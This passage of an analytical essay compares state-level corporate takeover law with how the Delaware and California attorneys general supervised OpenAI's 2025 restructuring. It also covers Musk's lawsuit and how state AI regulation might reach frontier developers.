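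In the United States, managers won the dispute over takeover law in the states while Congress did nothing. In Europe, managers' allies in national governments persuaded the EU to return the decision to member states. A compromise like Europe's would not help frontier developers much. A German company can follow German takeover law and ignore French law, but if Congress made its AI rules optional for states, a developer with one model would still have to meet the strictest state's rules on training.

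### OpenAI's two state supervisors

OpenAI's restructuring also gave state officials a decision that mattered far beyond their states. OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit based in California, founded to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AI able to match people at most mental work) benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary, controlled by the nonprofit's board, to raise money from investors. By late 2024 it planned to turn the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, which must balance profit against a stated public purpose, and to end the nonprofit's control over it.

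A charity has no shareholders to object if its directors transfer its assets for less than they are worth, so state attorneys general have the job of protecting it. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries. OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Attorney General Kathy Jennings opened a review in October 2024 and hired independent lawyers and financial advisers.

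California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had authority over charitable assets in his state. In December 2024 his office asked OpenAI how it would transfer assets out of the nonprofit and what they were worth. The Markup (2025) reports that the office cited OpenAI's founding documents, which irrevocably dedicated the assets to its charitable purpose.

### Rivals and critics who intervened

Meta wrote to Bonta the same month and asked him to stop the conversion. It argued that other founders could start a company as a charity, collect tax-deductible donations and convert it once it became valuable if OpenAI succeeded. The argument was reasonable, but Meta also competed with OpenAI.

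Elon Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million in its early years and left in 2018. In 2024, a year after founding xAI, he sued, accusing OpenAI's leaders of betraying its charitable purpose. In February 2025 he led a bid of about $97 billion for the assets the nonprofit controlled. OpenAI rejected the bid and later countersued, calling it a sham meant to disrupt its fundraising. In August the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, let that claim proceed, according to the Daily Journal's *Judge lets OpenAI countersue Musk over 'sham' bid, harassment* (2025). Whatever Musk's motives, his bid gave the attorneys general a price to compare with what the nonprofit would receive.

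*Musk loses case against OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026) reports that evidence at the later trial included texts between Musk and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, about possibly trying to buy OpenAI together. Two rivals that had publicly opposed the restructuring had thus at least discussed gaining control of the company themselves.

Civil-society groups had less money but fewer conflicts of interest. In April 2025 nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned Bonta to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. On May 5 OpenAI abandoned its plan to end the nonprofit's control. Jennings's office attributed the change to pressure from her and Bonta, while OpenAI also credited its talks with civic leaders. Ten days later, OpenAI still accused the petitioners of "serious misconceptions" about its charitable focus in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025).

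### The 2025 agreements

Bonta signed an agreement with OpenAI on October 27, 2025, and Jennings announced the next day that she would not object to the restructuring. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the new company, a stake then worth $130 billion. It kept the sole power to appoint the company's directors and can also remove them.

Several conditions concern safety. When the company's directors decide a safety or security question, they may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a model's release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the company's board but can attend its meetings. OpenAI must also tell Delaware in advance about significant changes to how it is run.

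On this point the agreement is stricter than California's SB 53, which lets a developer release a dangerous model as long as it follows its own framework. But OpenAI's foundation, not a state official, has the power to halt a release. The foundation and the company share most of their directors, who would therefore largely be supervising themselves. Delaware required only two of the foundation's directors, including Kolter, to stay off the company's board, and gave OpenAI a year to arrange it.

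Critics disagreed about how much the officials had won. Some told CalMatters, in *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025), that the nonprofit had control in name but the company could still end up making the decisions. Not For Private Gain, a coalition that had fought the original plan, counted 20 concessions. Its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) called the result contrary to OpenAI's mission but a substantial improvement on the first proposal.

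The officials also had local interests. OpenAI promised to stay in California, and Delaware, which earns much of its revenue from chartering companies, kept a prominent one. Senator Chris Coons said the deal reinforced Delaware's position "at the forefront of corporate governance", according to his office's *Senator Coons statement on Delaware agreement with OpenAI* (2025). A state that needs companies to choose it has some reason to avoid a reputation for blocking their plans, though this does not show that Jennings went easy on OpenAI.

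### Musk's suit

Neither the attorneys general nor a court blocked OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company. In March 2025 Gonzalez Rogers refused Musk's request to block it while his case continued. She called it a "toss-up" whether his donations had created a charitable trust, according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. By the start of the trial in April 2026, Musk had reduced the 26 claims in his November 2024 complaint to two, Fortune (2026) reported. He wanted the court to undo the restructuring, remove Sam Altman and Greg Brockman from OpenAI's leadership, and return more than $130 billion to the nonprofit.

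On May 18 the jury found unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Its verdict was advisory, but the judge accepted it and dismissed the claims. Because the jurors decided the case on timing, they did not have to decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. OpenAI's lawyer called the suit an attempt to "sabotage a competitor", while Musk said he had lost on a "calendar technicality" (CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*).

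Musk said he would appeal, but unresolved parts of the case are delaying any appeal. According to Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, he asked for a separate final judgment on the charity claims so that he could appeal immediately. The judge had not granted one when the analysis was published, some time after August. His remaining claims are about competition and include an allegation that OpenAI and Microsoft used exclusive arrangements to shut out rivals such as xAI. The judge has expressed doubt about these claims, given the "fierce competition" in AI. She appointed a mediator on July 1.

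Musk's companies have a separate antitrust suit against OpenAI in Texas over the use of ChatGPT on iPhones. Apple settled in September, leaving OpenAI as the only defendant in a jury trial due to begin on March 15, 2027, according to Infobae's *Un juez fijó para marzo el juicio de las empresas de Musk* (2026).

### How far the comparison goes

State officials decided questions of national importance in both disputes. In the 1980s legislators mostly gave managers the protection they asked for. In 2025 two attorneys general made OpenAI's managers accept conditions, but let most of the restructuring go ahead and left the same people in charge.

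The officials' legal duties explain much of the difference. Jennings had to represent OpenAI's beneficiaries wherever they lived, while legislators had no such duty to out-of-state shareholders. OpenAI also faced a deadline, because SoftBank, a Japanese investor, could have cut a planned investment by billions of dollars if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of 2025. Needing official consent by then put OpenAI in a weak position to refuse conditions.

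California acted first in regulating its own AI companies, although the takeover laws suggest that it would protect them and leave other states to regulate them. That pattern partly held until the autumn of 2026, since New York and Illinois had gone further than SB 53 in some respects. California has since proposed the strictest rules and sued OpenAI. An AI accident would harm the state's residents along with everyone else, whereas Connecticut's residents lost little when Aetna's managers became harder to remove.

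The takeover comparison also fails because the two kinds of law reach different companies. Only the state that charters a company can apply the second-generation takeover laws to it, so a company that dislikes them can move its charter. A frontier developer cannot escape SB 53 by moving to Texas as long as it offers its models in California. Developers are also better placed than the takeover bidders were, because they know which states are likely to regulate them and can lobby there every year.

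OpenAI's agreements are even harder to copy. The attorneys general had leverage because a charity controlled the company, and no charity controls Google, Meta or xAI. A federal limit on state AI laws might not affect the agreements, because they rest on charity law and OpenAI's consent. OpenAI could then still have to keep its safety promises to two states, though its competitors made no such promises.
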